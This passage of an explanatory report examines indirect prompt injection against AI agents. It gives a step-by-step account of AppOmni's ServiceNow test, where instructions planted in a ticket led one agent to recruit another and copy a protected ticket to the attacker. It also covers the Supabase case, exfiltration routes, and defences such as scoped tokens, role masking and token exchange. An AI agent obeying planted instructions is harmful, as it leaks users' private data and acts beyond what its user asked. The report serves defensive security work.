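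Willison credits Supabase with recommending a read-only setup, but criticises the reason its documentation gave, which was to prevent unintended changes to the database. A developer who read that might think the danger was an agent deleting something by mistake, and would not learn that a customer's message could direct the agent to private data. Willison urges Supabase to describe prompt injection explicitly.

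### Supabase's position in September 2025

Supabase's post of 16 September 2025 says that its writer's first reaction was to dispute how General Analysis had set up the server. The writer then accepted that the setup was realistic, because many of Supabase's users are "vibe coders", who build software largely by describing it to a model. They often work alone, without a security team, and develop directly on the production database, which holds their customers' live data.

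The post says the risk is real for anyone who connects an agent to a production database without further safeguards, whoever made the database. It also says that the warnings in query results and experiments in detecting dangerous content had reduced the risk but not eliminated it. This is more cautious than the engineer's assessment in July, although the engineer had also called the measures incomplete.

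No customer is publicly known to have lost data through MCP, and Supabase stated that nobody had reported such a loss. The absence of reports is weak evidence that none occurred, because a leak like the one in the demonstration would appear in the database's logs as valid queries from a developer's tool. To notice anything wrong, a company would have to compare those queries with what the developer had asked for. Pomerium calls the demonstration a "data leak" in the title of its summary, which may lead readers to think that a real company lost its keys.

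Supabase's main advice is never to connect an agent directly to production data. It says it built the server for developing and testing applications, and it recommends using a development database or a copy with personal details removed. A test database with invented customers would have prevented the exploit, because it would have contained neither the attacker's message nor any keys worth stealing. But the developer in the demonstration could not have used it to see the latest support tickets from customers, which was the request that triggered the exploit.

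The post also announced plans for a version of the server that would use an application's existing permissions and row-level security policies. The rules in the table above would then apply to the agent, but how much they protected would depend on the identity it ran under. If the agent ran as a support worker, the database would withhold the integration tokens. The planted text could still cause the agent to copy one customer's messages into another customer's ticket, because a support worker may read and write both.

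At the time of the post, Supabase had never hosted the server for its users, who installed the open-source software themselves or had another company host it. Supabase has since launched a hosted version, and Keycard connects to it with OAuth tokens. In its current documentation, Supabase describes a confirmation step for destructive SQL but warns that the step does not replace manual approval, because some clients can respond to it automatically.

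## The ServiceNow case: an injected agent recruits others under the same user's authority

In November 2025 the security company AppOmni published a case in which the agent that read the planted text lacked some of the tools it needed to follow the instructions in it, unlike the agents in the GitHub and Supabase demonstrations. The agent worked inside ServiceNow, whose software found a second agent to complete the task. A user with almost no rights then received the contents of a ticket they were not allowed to read.

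Aaron Costello, who then led AppOmni's security research, ran the test and calls the technique *second-order prompt injection*, in which the agent that reads the planted instructions gets other agents to carry them out. CyberScoop uses the term more loosely, for attacks that manipulate agents through the data they process. That definition covers any indirect prompt injection, including the GitHub and Supabase attacks, and omits the recruitment of other agents, which is new in this case.

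### Tickets and agents in ServiceNow

When an employee files a ticket in ServiceNow about a broken laptop, the platform stores it as a record in a database table for the IT support staff to work through. *Access control lists* (ACLs) are rules for who may read or change a record. For example, they can let an employee file tickets but not read anyone else's. MacAndrew (2025) reports in *AppOmni launches AgentGuard to secure ServiceNow AI agents* that 8,400 businesses use ServiceNow.

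Now Assist is ServiceNow's set of AI features. ServiceNow's *Explore Now Assist AI agents* gives the example of a password reset by four agents: one interprets the request, another verifies the account, a third runs a security check and the last resets the password. In this design, an administrator builds several narrow agents and gives each the tools for its part of the work. Employees and support staff reach them through a chat window.

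Splitting the work in this way can prevent an agent that can only read tickets from changing anything, but Costello's test showed that this depends on which other agents it can call.

### How one agent finds another

An administrator can arrange agents in a fixed workflow, but Now Assist agents can also call on each other without one. Costello calls this *agent discovery*. It depends on three settings, and at the time of the test all of them were on by default:

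- **The language model supports discovery.** Customers could choose between ServiceNow's own Now LLM, which was the default, and a model from Azure OpenAI. Both supported it.
- **The agents belong to the same team.** ServiceNow automatically groups agents into a team when someone deploys them to the same chat assistant. Costello writes that users often don't realise this has happened.
- **Each agent is discoverable.** ServiceNow marks an agent as discoverable when somebody publishes it.

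The last of these settings appears to administrators as a switch. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, updated in March 2026, explains that a discoverable agent "is invoked when matched with a user's utterance". A reader would conclude that the switch controls which agents can answer a person in the chat. The explanation doesn't mention that other agents may also find a discoverable agent.

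Two background components match agents to tasks. The AiA ReAct Engine passes information between agents and delegates tasks to them. To assign a task, it uses the Orchestrator, which searches for the most suitable agent. The search covers only discoverable agents in the team that belongs to the chat channel where the conversation began. Costello says that most users, and even administrators, don't know that these components exist.

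ServiceNow presents the arrangement as a strength of the product. *Understand the Now Assist AI agents*, which it published a few weeks before AppOmni's post, says that agents work in repeated steps and ask the Orchestrator for help when they run into difficulties. This is useful when a user's request needs a tool that the first agent lacks. But neither ServiceNow's description nor Costello's mentions a check on where the need for help came from. If the agent treats an instruction in a ticket as part of its task, the Orchestrator looks for an agent to carry it out, just as it would for the user's own request.

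### The test with two tickets

Costello deployed two agents to a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Both came with ServiceNow's product:

- The *Categorize ITSM incident AI agent* could read tickets about IT problems and summarise them from the values in their fields. (ITSM stands for IT service management.)
- The *Record Management AI agent* could read, create and update records in any table derived from ServiceNow's general table of tasks, which includes the table of incident tickets.

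Costello also created an ordinary user who could file tickets but not read other users' tickets. One existing ticket, INC0000001, contained information that this user was not allowed to see, and the ACLs blocked the user's direct access to it.

As the ordinary user, Costello then filed a new ticket, INC0000002, and wrote instructions in its description field for any agent that read it. The instructions required the agent to read the description of INC0000001 and copy it into the description of INC0000002 before continuing its original task. The last sentence allowed the agent to look for other agents if it couldn't do these things itself.

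The attack began when the administrator had the categorising agent handle INC0000002, a routine task that requires reading the ticket's description. The agent treated the planted instructions as a requirement of its task, but it had no tool for changing a ticket. It therefore recruited the record-management agent, which was discoverable, belonged to the same team, and had the tools to read one ticket and update another. The record-management agent copied the protected text into INC0000002, where the ordinary user could read it because they had filed that ticket.

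ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test, but that was not enough to stop the injected text. Costello doesn't say how the protection was configured or whether it raised any warning, so the test shows little about how often it stops other injections. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents and their safety documentation, found no published safety evaluations or outside tests of ServiceNow's agents that could provide this information.

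The attack had the same four parts as the other two. The agents' authority was the administrator's right to read INC0000001. The attacker could write in the ticket form, and an agent read that text when asked to categorise the new ticket. The return path was the attacker's own ticket, as in the Supabase demonstration, so the data again never left the product.

The attacker needed less inside knowledge than in the Supabase case, where the planted message named a particular table. Costello's text did not name the record-management agent or any tool, because the Orchestrator selects a suitable agent. It did name the ticket to copy, but tickets are numbered in sequence, so anyone who has filed one can guess the number of another. A real attacker might have to try several numbers before finding anything valuable.

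The administrator would also have had little reason to suspect anything. The planted text told the agent to resume the original task afterwards, so the administrator could still have received the expected category and summary. The stolen text went into the field that had held the instructions and would have replaced them, so anyone who opened INC0000002 later would have found only another ticket's description there.

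### More tools, the same authority

In the default configuration, neither agent in the test had rights of its own, so the weak agent was not borrowing the rights of a strong one. Costello writes that Now Assist agents, unless configured otherwise, run with the privilege of the user who started the interaction, not the user who wrote the malicious text. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents*, dated 11 September 2025, before Costello's post, also gives an agent's default identity as the "dynamic user", meaning the logged-in user who invoked it.

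An agent can therefore perform an operation only if it has a tool for it and the user has permission for it. Write P(u) for the set of operations that ServiceNow permits to user u, and T₁ and T₂ for the sets of operations that the tools of the categorising agent and the record-management agent can perform. The operations available to the planted text were then:

`before recruitment:  T₁ ∩ P(administrator)`

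`after recruitment:  (T₁ ∪ T₂) ∩ P(administrator)`

Recruitment added T₂, but P(administrator) is the same in both lines. However many agents join the task, they can do only what the administrator could have done personally.

| | Categorising agent alone | After recruitment |
|---|---|---|
| Whose rights apply | The administrator's | The administrator's |
| Do those rights cover INC0000001? | Yes | Yes |
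| Tools available | Read and summarise incident tickets | The same, plus read, create and update task records |
| Can the agents copy text into INC0000002? | No | Yes |

The access checks at ServiceNow followed the pattern of the other cases. `allow(administrator, read, INC0000001)` correctly returned yes, as did the check on updating INC0000002. Running `allow(attacker, read, INC0000001)` would have exposed the problem by returning no, as it did whenever the attacker, an ordinary user, tried to open the ticket directly.

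The attacker gained access only because an administrator started the conversation, so the agents ran with the administrator's rights. If the ordinary user had been able to use the chat channel and had asked the same two agents to copy INC0000001, the agents would have had the same tools and could have recruited each other in the same way. But they would have run with the ordinary user's rights, and ServiceNow would have refused to open the ticket.

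ServiceNow's default therefore prevents attacks like the earlier salary example, where an employee gets confidential records by asking an agent that has broader rights. It offers no protection when the user is entitled to the data but someone else wrote the instruction, so the same planted ticket is more dangerous when a more senior person processes it.

The default leaves a record that does not identify the attacker. ServiceNow says the platform logs transactions under the name of the agent that ran the workflow, and that administrators can see who approved an agent's action. Such logs could show an investigator that the record-management agent updated INC0000002 during the administrator's session. To find out why, the investigator would have to connect the update to the text the ordinary user put in the ticket.

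The categorising agent had to recruit another agent in this test only because it lacked an update tool. With that tool, it could have produced the same result alone, as in the Supabase demonstration. Discovery undid the separation between the reading agent and the writing agent. An administrator who reviewed only the categorising agent would have seen that it reads and summarises tickets, and might reasonably have judged it harmless. Costello concludes that the possible damage depends on the tools of all the agents in the team, and recommends splitting teams up by task.

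### The exception and the press accounts

The words "unless otherwise configured" matter because ServiceNow also lets an administrator run an agent as an "AI user", a separate account whose roles (named bundles of permissions) stay the same whoever invokes the agent. ServiceNow suggests this option for agents that need elevated privileges the invoking user might lack.

If a recruited agent ran in this way, recruitment could add authority as well as tools. When a junior support worker handled a planted ticket, the agent might then open records that the worker could not. The attack would combine the two forms of the problem, since the agent would act on a stranger's text and with more rights than its user. Costello's documented test did not use or need this configuration, because the administrator's rights were already sufficient.

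Some press reports present the exception as the finding. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* states that malicious low-privileged agents can recruit higher-privileged ones. In its example, a low-privileged "Workflow Triage Agent" asks a higher-privileged "Data Retrieval Agent" for a full export of a case, which then goes to an outside address. Neither agent appears in AppOmni's post. The article is also wrong about the first agent, which in Costello's test was an ordinary agent supplied by ServiceNow that had read a malicious ticket.

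The Hacker News is more accurate. It describes a benign agent recruiting "a more potent agent", which could mean one with more tools or one with more rights. It also quotes Costello's statement that agents run with the privilege of the user who started the interaction.

AppOmni is partly responsible for the confusion. Costello explains in the middle of the post whose rights the agents use, but in the conclusion he warns about "offloading tasks from low-privileged agents to more powerful ones". A reader who remembered only the conclusion would assume that each agent had its own level of privilege. A company that believed this would look for an over-privileged agent account to restrict. No such account exists in the default configuration, so the company would need to examine the rights of the people who use the agents.

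### Assigning a role and sending email

Costello reports that, with more complex instructions, an agent assigned roles, including the admin role, to a malicious user. In a ServiceNow installation set up to send email, Costello could also use the attack to email information out.

The role assignment would be the more serious result. Copying a ticket changes no one's rights, so the attacker has to wait for another administrator to handle another planted ticket before stealing anything else. A user given the admin role can log in and do whatever an administrator can do, without the agent. The confused-deputy exploit would then have led to ordinary privilege escalation. The agents would still not have exceeded the authority of the person who invoked them, because administrators may grant roles.

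In the documented test, the attacker had to own a ticket and be able to read it to get the data back. Emailing the data to an outside address would remove that requirement, but a company that monitors outgoing mail might notice the message.

Costello documents these two results in much less detail than the ticket test, giving each a single sentence that omits the planted text, the agents involved and the steps. The description of the record-management agent also doesn't explain how the role assignment worked, because the agent's tools in the November post reach only tables derived from the task table, and ServiceNow stores users' role assignments elsewhere. In a later post, from January 2026, AppOmni describes an agent of the same name with a tool that could create records in any table. That tool would be sufficient to assign a role, but Costello doesn't say in the November post whether the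 test used it.

The January post also complicates the claim that the attack works on default settings. TechRadar writes that Now Assist "needs to be left in default setup" for it to work, which is right about discovery, since all three discovery settings were defaults. But Costello states that the attacks succeed only when tools run without asking a person for approval, and according to the January post, the tool for creating records was set to require approval. The November post doesn't make clear whether the update tool in the ticket test ran without approval by default or because Costello had changed it.

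Like Invariant, AppOmni doesn't report the number of attempts or a success rate. Costello also doesn't say which of the two language models the agents used.

### ServiceNow's answer

Costello contacted ServiceNow's security team before publishing. ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and updated its documentation to describe it more clearly. Costello agrees that there was no bug, and called the discovery alarming because it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options".

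"Intended" fairly describes the individual parts. ServiceNow wanted agents to find each other and to work with the rights of the person using them. It almost certainly did not intend to let a ticket's author direct an administrator's agents, but no component malfunctioned to allow this. Similarly, the GitHub and Supabase servers did what their designers had specified.

ServiceNow, however, had more control over the outcome than either of them. Invariant and General Analysis connected a vendor's server to an agent application made by another company. ServiceNow supplied both agents, the components that connected them, the default settings and the protection against injection. It also had access to the administrator's request and the ticket, so it could in principle have compared the update with the task. A customer could have changed the settings, but would first have had to know that publishing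 two agents to one assistant allowed each to call the other.

AppOmni had a commercial interest in the finding. On 19 November 2025 AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents and blocks prompt injection, and Costello's post recommends it several times. This interest may have influenced Costello's warning that companies which don't examine their configurations closely are "likely already at risk". However, ServiceNow confirmed AppOmni's description of how the agents behave.

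No company is publicly known to have lost data this way. The AI Agent Index lists AppOmni's work as "risk research, not an incident report". As with Supabase, a real attack would be hard to notice in the logs.

### Changes to the platform since the test

ServiceNow has changed the product in several ways, although it has not publicly presented these changes as a response to Costello's test. TechRadar credits The Hacker News for its account of ServiceNow's response, but adds that the company "won't be making any changes". The Hacker News reports only that ServiceNow said the system worked as intended and updated the documentation.

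ServiceNow removed the record-management agent as part of its immediate response to a separate flaw, which AppOmni reported on 23 October 2025. The agent may therefore have been gone by the time the post about agent discovery appeared. The separate flaw, which Knowles (2026) reports on in *'BodySnatcher' flaw lets hackers hijack ServiceNow AI agents*, let outsiders impersonate ServiceNow users through a failure to check who was calling, not through an injection. Nobody can now repeat the ticket test with the same pair of agents, but AppOmni points out that customers may build agents that are just as powerful.

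The change closest to the central problem arrived in December 2025. Victor Chen, a ServiceNow employee, describes it as role masking, a required setting that limits an agent to some of the invoking user's roles. The administrator lists the roles that the agent may use, and the agent runs with those that appear both on this list and among the user's own:

`agent's roles = user's roles ∩ approved roles`

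ServiceNow's *Role masking in AI agents* explains that a mask can only remove roles, so an agent never gains a role that the user lacks. According to ServiceNow's *Define security controls for an AI agent*, an administrator with sufficient access can bypass the requirement by ticking a box that allows all roles, though ServiceNow advises against doing so.

Role masking might have prevented some of Costello's results but not others. A mask that left out the admin role should prevent an agent from making the attacker an administrator, if only administrators can grant that role. Masking would not necessarily have protected INC0000001, because an agent that manages support tickets needs a role that can read them, and that role is likely to cover all employees' tickets.

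In 2026 ServiceNow also changed who may start an agent. According to its *Implement access control in AI agents*, nobody can invoke an agent on a newly activated installation until an administrator has created an ACL for it. Customers who upgrade from an earlier version have to opt in. This would not have stopped the ticket test, because an administrator, not the attacker, invoked the agent. ServiceNow warns that these ACLs control who can invoke an agent, not what it can do afterwards.

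The same page, updated in September 2026, defines the dynamic user more broadly than the documentation did a year earlier. The invoker can be a person, an automated trigger, a workflow or a "parent agent", so an agent called by another agent takes on its caller's identity. Under the default settings, that identity is still the user who began the conversation. But if a workflow runs as an AI user with elevated roles and calls an agent set to run as a dynamic user, the agent gets its roles from that AI user. Administrators therefore have to trace the calls back to their start to find out what a recruited agent can access.

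ServiceNow describes these controls as ways to give agents the least privilege they need. Its September 2026 page on access control does not mention prompt injection, or that an agent may follow instructions from a ticket's author.

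## Limiting what the agent's credentials can reach

*Least privilege* means that a program should hold only the permissions its work requires. For an agent, this limits the harm a planted instruction can do even if the model obeys it. The limit has to be in place before the agent reads anything, and the service has to enforce it, because the model may be following the attacker once it has read a planted instruction.

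### A GitHub token for one repository

GitHub has two kinds of personal access token. A classic token has broad scopes, and GitHub (2022) gives the example of the scope `repo`, which opens all data in every private repository the user can access, with no end date. In the same post, from October 2022, GitHub introduced fine-grained tokens. These have more than 50 separate permissions, each of which the user can set to no access, read, or read and write, and the user can also limit the token to chosen repositories. GitHub then allows a call only if two conditions hold:

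`permitted(user, operation, resource) AND covered(token, operation, resource)`

In Invariant's demonstration, the second condition added nothing because the token covered everything the user could open. With a token limited to pacman, the agent could still have fixed the project's issues. It would also have read the planted issue and might have tried to obey it, but GitHub would have denied it access to the private repositories.

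Fine-grained tokens don't suit every developer. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* lists several gaps, including that they can't be used to contribute to public repositories where the user isn't a member, or to access several organisations at once. A developer who wants help with both their own private projects and other people's open-source projects needs either two tokens or one classic token with the `repo` scope, and one token is less trouble. The June 2026 README for GitHub's MCP server advises granting minimum scopes and using separate tokens for separate projects, but `repo` is first in GitHub's list of minimum scopes.

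Users can also sign in to GitHub's hosted server through OAuth. GitHub (2025) calls this more secure than a personal access token because the credentials are short-lived and refresh automatically. Short-lived credentials help against theft but not against a planted issue, because the agent acts on the issue while the token is valid.

The server also has restrictions, most of them optional. By default it loads the tools for repositories, issues and pull requests, which together cover every step of the leak. A user can select individual tools or start the server in read-only mode, which skips every writing tool, even one named in the configuration. Read-only mode would have stopped the agent from posting the private data, but it would also have stopped the agent from addressing the issues, as the user had asked. Removing the file-reading tool, which can open files in private repositories, would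 also have blocked the task, because the agent needed that tool to read pacman's code.

Filtering by OAuth scope, which GitHub (2026) announced in January, has the same limitation when the scope is `repo`. The filter can hide a tool, but the scope still covers all the user's private repositories. The leak depended on which repository the agent opened, so only a limit on repositories addresses it.

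Lockdown mode, the optional filter for strangers' text, limits what the agent reads but doesn't change what its credentials allow it to do. When the mode is on, a request to read a single issue returns an error if the issue's author can't push to the repository, and the results omit comments and reviews by people without push access. GitHub's December 2025 list of affected functions doesn't include listing or searching issues. The mode doesn't affect private repositories.

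### A worked example with 41 repositories

Suppose an account has 1 public repository and 40 private ones, and its owner gives an agent 20 tasks in one month. Eighteen of the tasks involve only the public project. The other two each reuse code in that project from a different private repository. An attacker's issue stays in the public tracker all month, and the agent reads it during every task.

One way to measure the risk is to count the private repositories the agent could read during each task and add up the counts:

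`exposure = r₁ + r₂ + … + r₂₀`

where rₜ is the number of private repositories readable during task t.

| Token | Readable private repositories per task | Exposure over the month | Different private repositories at risk | Tasks the agent can finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account-wide | 40 | 800 | 40 | 20 |
| Public repository only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| Fixed token for the public repository and the two private ones | 2 | 40 | 2 | 20 |
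| New token for each task | 0 in 18 tasks, 1 in two tasks | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The one-repository token is the safest, but it blocks two tasks. A user who hits this limit is likely to widen the token and may not narrow it again. The fixed token for three repositories and the token issued per task put the same two private repositories at risk, but the fixed token gives the attacker more opportunities. It lets the planted issue reach both repositories during any of the 20 tasks, while per-task tokens let it reach one repository during each of two tasks.

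The probability of a leak depends on exposure, but also on how often the model obeys the text and whether anyone is watching. The count also gives every repository equal weight, although one of the two at risk might hold the only secret worth stealing.

The scope of a per-task token has to be based on the user's request alone. If the agent could ask for more access after reading the issues, an attacker could use the planted issue to prompt it to ask. When the request names the repository, as in "Fix the open issues in pacman", a simple program could issue the right token. For a request like "Do what we did for the last customer", a person or a model would have to work out which repositories the user meant.

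GitHub's Copilot cloud agent comes close to this design. By default, it connects to the GitHub MCP server with a token that has read-only access to the current repository. The repository where the task begins determines the scope, so nobody has to choose it. However, every task in that repository gets the same scope, and an administrator can replace the token with a broader one. A team whose work spans several repositories has a reason to do so.

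### Supabase's settings

A developer can limit Supabase's MCP server with three optional settings in the server's web address. `project_ref` restricts the server to one project, `read_only` prevents writing, and `features` selects groups of tools. Supabase says the address in its dashboard or documentation comes with these settings filled in. The basic address in the server's README has none of them, so an agent using it can reach every project in the account and use every tool group except storage.

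Project scoping would not have affected General Analysis's exploit, because the tickets and the keys were in the same project, but it would have protected the developer's other projects from the same message. Tool groups would not have helped either, because the request for the latest tickets and the theft both used the tool that runs SQL. Disabling that tool to prevent the theft would also have blocked the request.

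Read-only mode would have stopped the last step, the agent's insert into the attacker's ticket. In this mode the server runs SQL as a PostgreSQL user that cannot write, and it disables eleven tools that make changes, such as those that deploy code or merge branches. The agent's query on `integration_tokens` would still have succeeded, because the setting does not restrict which tables the agent can read. Supabase wrote in September 2025 that prompt injection "remains the number one concern" in read-only mode.

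After that query, the keys would be in the model's context, and the attacker would need another way to receive them. The agent could email them or post them to a public GitHub repository if Cursor were also connected to either. If the agent could open web pages, it could request an address on the attacker's server with the keys in it. A single select statement could read and send the keys if the project had a database extension that fetches web pages from within a query and the read-only user could run it. The developer might also paste the agent's answer into a reply to the customer without noticing that it contained the keys.

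A developer has to judge the scope of all the agent's credentials together. A read-only database connection and a write-only connection to a public website each look safe alone, but an agent that holds both has everything the exploit requires.

A limit on tables would have stopped the theft one step earlier. In PostgreSQL, a developer can create a role that can read the two support tables and nothing else:

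```sql
create role ticket_agent login;
grant usage on schema public to ticket_agent;
grant select on support_tickets, support_messages to ticket_agent;
```

The project's row-level policies would also have to let this role see the tickets. If the agent then queried `integration_tokens`, PostgreSQL would refuse.

| Limit on the agent | List the tickets | Read the keys | Write to the attacker's ticket |
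|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes |
| One project | yes | yes | yes |
| Read-only mode | yes | yes | no |
| Role that can read only the ticket tables | yes | no | no |

Even the role in the last row can read every customer's messages, because a request for the latest tickets requires that access. Planted text could direct the agent to send those messages out through another connection.

Supabase's official MCP server has no setting for the table-level role. A developer who wants it needs another tool, such as Supabase's separate MCP server for PostgREST, the software that gives an application's users access to its database through the web. Supabase is also previewing temporary database access, which gives a team member one or more database roles for between a few minutes and 90 days. An owner could use this to grant `ticket_agent` for an afternoon, but the feature is for people who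 connect to the database and isn't part of the MCP server's setup.

Until August 2026, a Supabase personal access token could do everything its owner's account could. That month, Supabase (2026) began offering a small group of users tokens limited to chosen projects and permissions. The new tokens did not yet work with the MCP server, so Supabase told anyone who needed the server to create an account-wide token, the kind it otherwise advised against.

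Supabase has since closed that gap. According to its *Personal Access Tokens*, tokens created in the dashboard are now scoped by default, and the MCP server accepts a call only if the token includes the permission for that tool. Developers can still create a full-access token, which the dashboard marks "Legacy" and which also covers projects they create or join later. The browser login for Supabase's command-line tool still produces a full-access token.

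A scoped token is a stronger limit than a setting in the address, because the address restricts only the calls that go through it. If the address includes `read_only=true` but the token has full access, a coding agent that can open its own configuration file and run commands could use the token to call Supabase directly. With a scoped token, Supabase would refuse that call too.

However, the new permissions would not have stopped the theft of the keys. The tool that runs SQL needs permission to read the database, and that permission covers the whole database. In September 2025 Supabase had announced plans for both "tool-level and data-level permissions". The current list has a permission for each tool but none for individual tables.

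### ServiceNow's teams and role masks

Costello's main structural advice is to put ServiceNow agents into separate teams, each containing only the agents for one job. In the ticket test, this would have kept the categorising agent from finding the record-management agent. It would still have read the planted text, but it could not have copied INC0000001 into the attacker's ticket.

The agent would still have run with the administrator's right to open every ticket. AppOmni accepts that separation "does not eliminate all risk", because attackers can still use planted text to misuse whatever abilities the remaining team has. To be useful, a categorising team might need to write its result to the ticket. If its tool could change any field, an attacker could again get data out through the description. The agent could leak very little through a tool that can set only the category.

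ServiceNow makes an administrator choose which chat assistants can invoke a new agent. The instructions for this step, *Select channels and status for an AI agent*, don't mention teams or discovery. If the platform still groups agents by assistant, as it did when Costello tested it, an administrator who follows the instructions also decides, without being told, which agents can call each other.

Role masking limits an agent's authority. ServiceNow's *Enable Role Masking for Agents* lists a default value of true but a fallback value of false for the controlling property, and tells administrators to make sure the property exists.

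Masks can apply to a workflow, to each agent in it and to some tools. ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio* sets out the order. The platform first reduces the user's roles to those on the workflow's list, and then reduces the remainder to those on the agent's list:

`agent's roles = user's roles ∩ workflow's list ∩ agent's list`

If the tool is a skill with its own mask, the platform reduces the roles again. A later step therefore can't restore a role that an earlier mask removed, unless an agent runs as an AI user and so has that account's fixed roles.

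Two features of the platform encourage long role lists. ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*, updated in November 2026, describes how several business units can share an agent and each add the roles they need, so the list grows to cover every unit. An ordinary employee gains no extra access from this, but an agent that an administrator invokes may receive every role on the list. Second, an agent fails to run if its user doesn't satisfy the access rules of every component assigned to it, even components the task doesn't use. An administrator may find it easiest to stop these errors by granting more roles.

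Even a short list would probably not have given the agent access to only one of the two tickets in Costello's test, since the same role likely gives access to both. To limit the agent to one ticket, its permission would have to name that ticket.

### Separate identities for the user and the agent

The settings described so far narrow the user's authority, but in most of them the service still receives each call as if the user had made it. If the credential also identified the agent, the service could apply stricter rules to the agent than to the user.

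*Token exchange* makes this possible. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, standardised it in 2020 as RFC 8693. It works in four steps:

1. The user signs in, and the agent's application receives a token for the user.
2. The agent has a credential of its own.
3. The application sends both to an authorisation server and asks for access to a particular service.
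4. The server checks its rules and returns a new token that names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor.

The contents of such a token might look like this, with invented values:

```json
{
  "sub": "ukend0464",
  "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" },
  "aud": "https://mcp.example.com",
  "scope": "issues:read pulls:write"
}
```

The service can then require both parties to have permission:

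`allow(user, operation, resource) AND allow(agent, operation, resource)`

This rule would stop an employee from looking up colleagues' salaries through a company agent, because the employee fails the first condition. It would also have stopped the GitHub leak if the account's owner had barred the coding agent from private repositories. But a general assistant that is allowed to read private repositories passes both conditions, no matter who wrote the instruction it is following.

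Token exchange is also of limited use when agents hand work to each other. A token can record the earlier agents in a chain, but under RFC 8693 services should base access decisions only on the subject and the current actor. In the ServiceNow test, the current actor would have been the record-management agent, which was allowed to update tickets. The record of earlier agents would only have helped an investigator afterwards.

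Commercial identity systems already support token exchange, but the setup instructions for the GitHub and Supabase servers describe a simpler arrangement, in which the agent's application uses an OAuth login or a personal access token. Newer proposals adapt the standards to agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes one token for the agent's identity and another for what the user has delegated to it. It also suggests translating a user's plain-language limits into formal access rules. A 2025 IETF draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension: On-Behalf-Of User Authorization for AI Agents*, would name the agent on the user's consent screen. Anyone can submit an IETF draft, and it has no standing as a standard.

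*Audience-bound tokens* are further along. Each token names its intended service in the `aud` field above, and any other service must reject it. Another IETF standard from 2020, RFC 8707, lets an application specify the service when it requests the token. The Model Context Protocol has included RFC 8707 in its authorisation rules since June 2025. These rules prevent a malicious server from using a token it receives elsewhere. They would have made no difference in the GitHub or Supabase case, because each token went to its intended service.

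A shared server adds another risk. GitHub's January 2026 announcement describes a mode in which one MCP server works for a whole company and forwards each user's own token. If a request has no token, the server uses the one in its own configuration. If the company gives this fallback token broad access, a caller with few or no rights could act with the server's rights, as in Hardy's compiler example.

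### Capabilities

Hardy's remedy, the capability, is a reference to a specific resource that carries its own permission. An agent given capabilities can use only those references, whereas an agent with a scoped token can name any repository and GitHub checks whether the token covers it. Under capabilities, the words "all the developer's repositories" in a stranger's issue would not supply a reference the agent could use to open any of them.

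In the ServiceNow test, the administrator's request would have produced one reference, for reading and categorising INC0000002. For Supabase, an application could handle tickets one at a time and give the agent a reference that lets it read and answer a single ticket. Text planted in that ticket could then leak only the ticket itself, to the person who wrote it. This approach works better for replying to individual customers than for the request in the demonstration, because listing the latest tickets required access to many customers' messages at once.

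Capability-like credentials are common outside AI. For example, a cloud storage service can issue a link that lets anyone who has it open one file for an hour. The main services that agents connect to mostly use accounts and scopes instead, and the documentation for the three products here describes nothing as narrow as a reference to a single issue or ticket.

Supabase recommends that companies which run their own model consider CaMeL ("CApabilities for MachinE Learning"), which uses the word "capability" differently from Hardy. In CaMeL, a capability is a label on a piece of data that records where the data came from and who may receive it. Unlike Hardy's capabilities, which control what the agent can open, these labels control where data can go after the agent has read it.

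None of these mechanisms gives the service everything that Surapani and colleagues would include in a tool call. Token exchange can supply the chain of principals, and a per-task token can supply the scope that the user delegated, but none of them supplies the request's provenance, meaning whose text led the model to make it.

### The objection that the tokens were misconfigured

Some critics conclude that these exploits are ordinary configuration mistakes, because settings are available to limit an agent's access. flyingpenguin argued this about GitHub, and AppOmni similarly calls the ServiceNow attack "entirely enabled by controllable configurations".

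This account largely fits the three demonstrations. In each one, the agent had far more authority than the user's request needed. Fixing pacman's issues didn't require access to any private repository, listing tickets didn't require the integration tokens or write access, and categorising INC0000002 didn't require access to INC0000001. An agent with only the necessary authority could have done each job, and the attacker would not have received the data.

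But "misconfigured" is only partly accurate, because it suggests that users ignored a better setting. GitHub's users had one, with the gaps described above. Supabase's users could choose read-only mode, but they could not narrow its access tokens until more than a year after the demonstration. ServiceNow's customers would have had to undo a grouping that the platform had made for them. Supabase also says that a security team would never have approved the demonstrated setup, but many of its users have no such team.

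Even a perfect configuration leaves some tasks exposed, because they need both private data and a stranger's text. Suppose someone reports a bug in a public project, and the cause is in a private library that the project uses. To fix it, the agent has to read the report, read the private library and publish a change. The narrowest token that allows this covers one public and one private repository, and an instruction planted in the report can still direct the agent to copy the private code into the pull request. In the worked example, the two tasks that still had an exposure of one under per-task tokens are of this kind.

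A support agent that looks for a known solution is in the same position, because it has to compare a new ticket with other customers' past tickets and then write to the new customer. But an agent that answers a question about a customer's own invoice needs only that customer's records. Limiting its credentials to those records solves the problem, because the only private data it can reach already belongs to the customer who wrote the question.

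The objection therefore holds for tasks that don't need both the private data and the outside text, and for tasks where both belong to the same person. For other tasks, a narrower credential reduces the loss from 40 repositories to one, but it can't protect that one, because the agent needs the same access the attack uses to do what the user asked.

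## Stopping injected text from directing authorised actions

When a task needs both private data and text from strangers, narrowing the agent's credential can't remove the danger, so the remaining option is to control what the agent does with its access. The simplest controls rely on the model to ignore planted instructions. Others depend less on the model's behaviour because they put a person, a fixed rule or a separate program between the text and the tools.

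### Training models to resist

Developers train models on examples of planted instructions so that the models learn to treat a tool's output as information, not as instructions. Claude 4 Opus, which followed the instructions Invariant planted in an issue in May 2025, has had several successors, and attacks on the most resistant models of 2026 rarely succeed.

The system card for Claude Opus 5, the safety document Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, includes results from a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built with the UK and US governments' AI institutes and several developers. In its 28 scenarios, an attacker tries to make an agent do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data. The benchmark uses a fixed set of 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked well across different models and not adapted to the model under test.

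| Model | Chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
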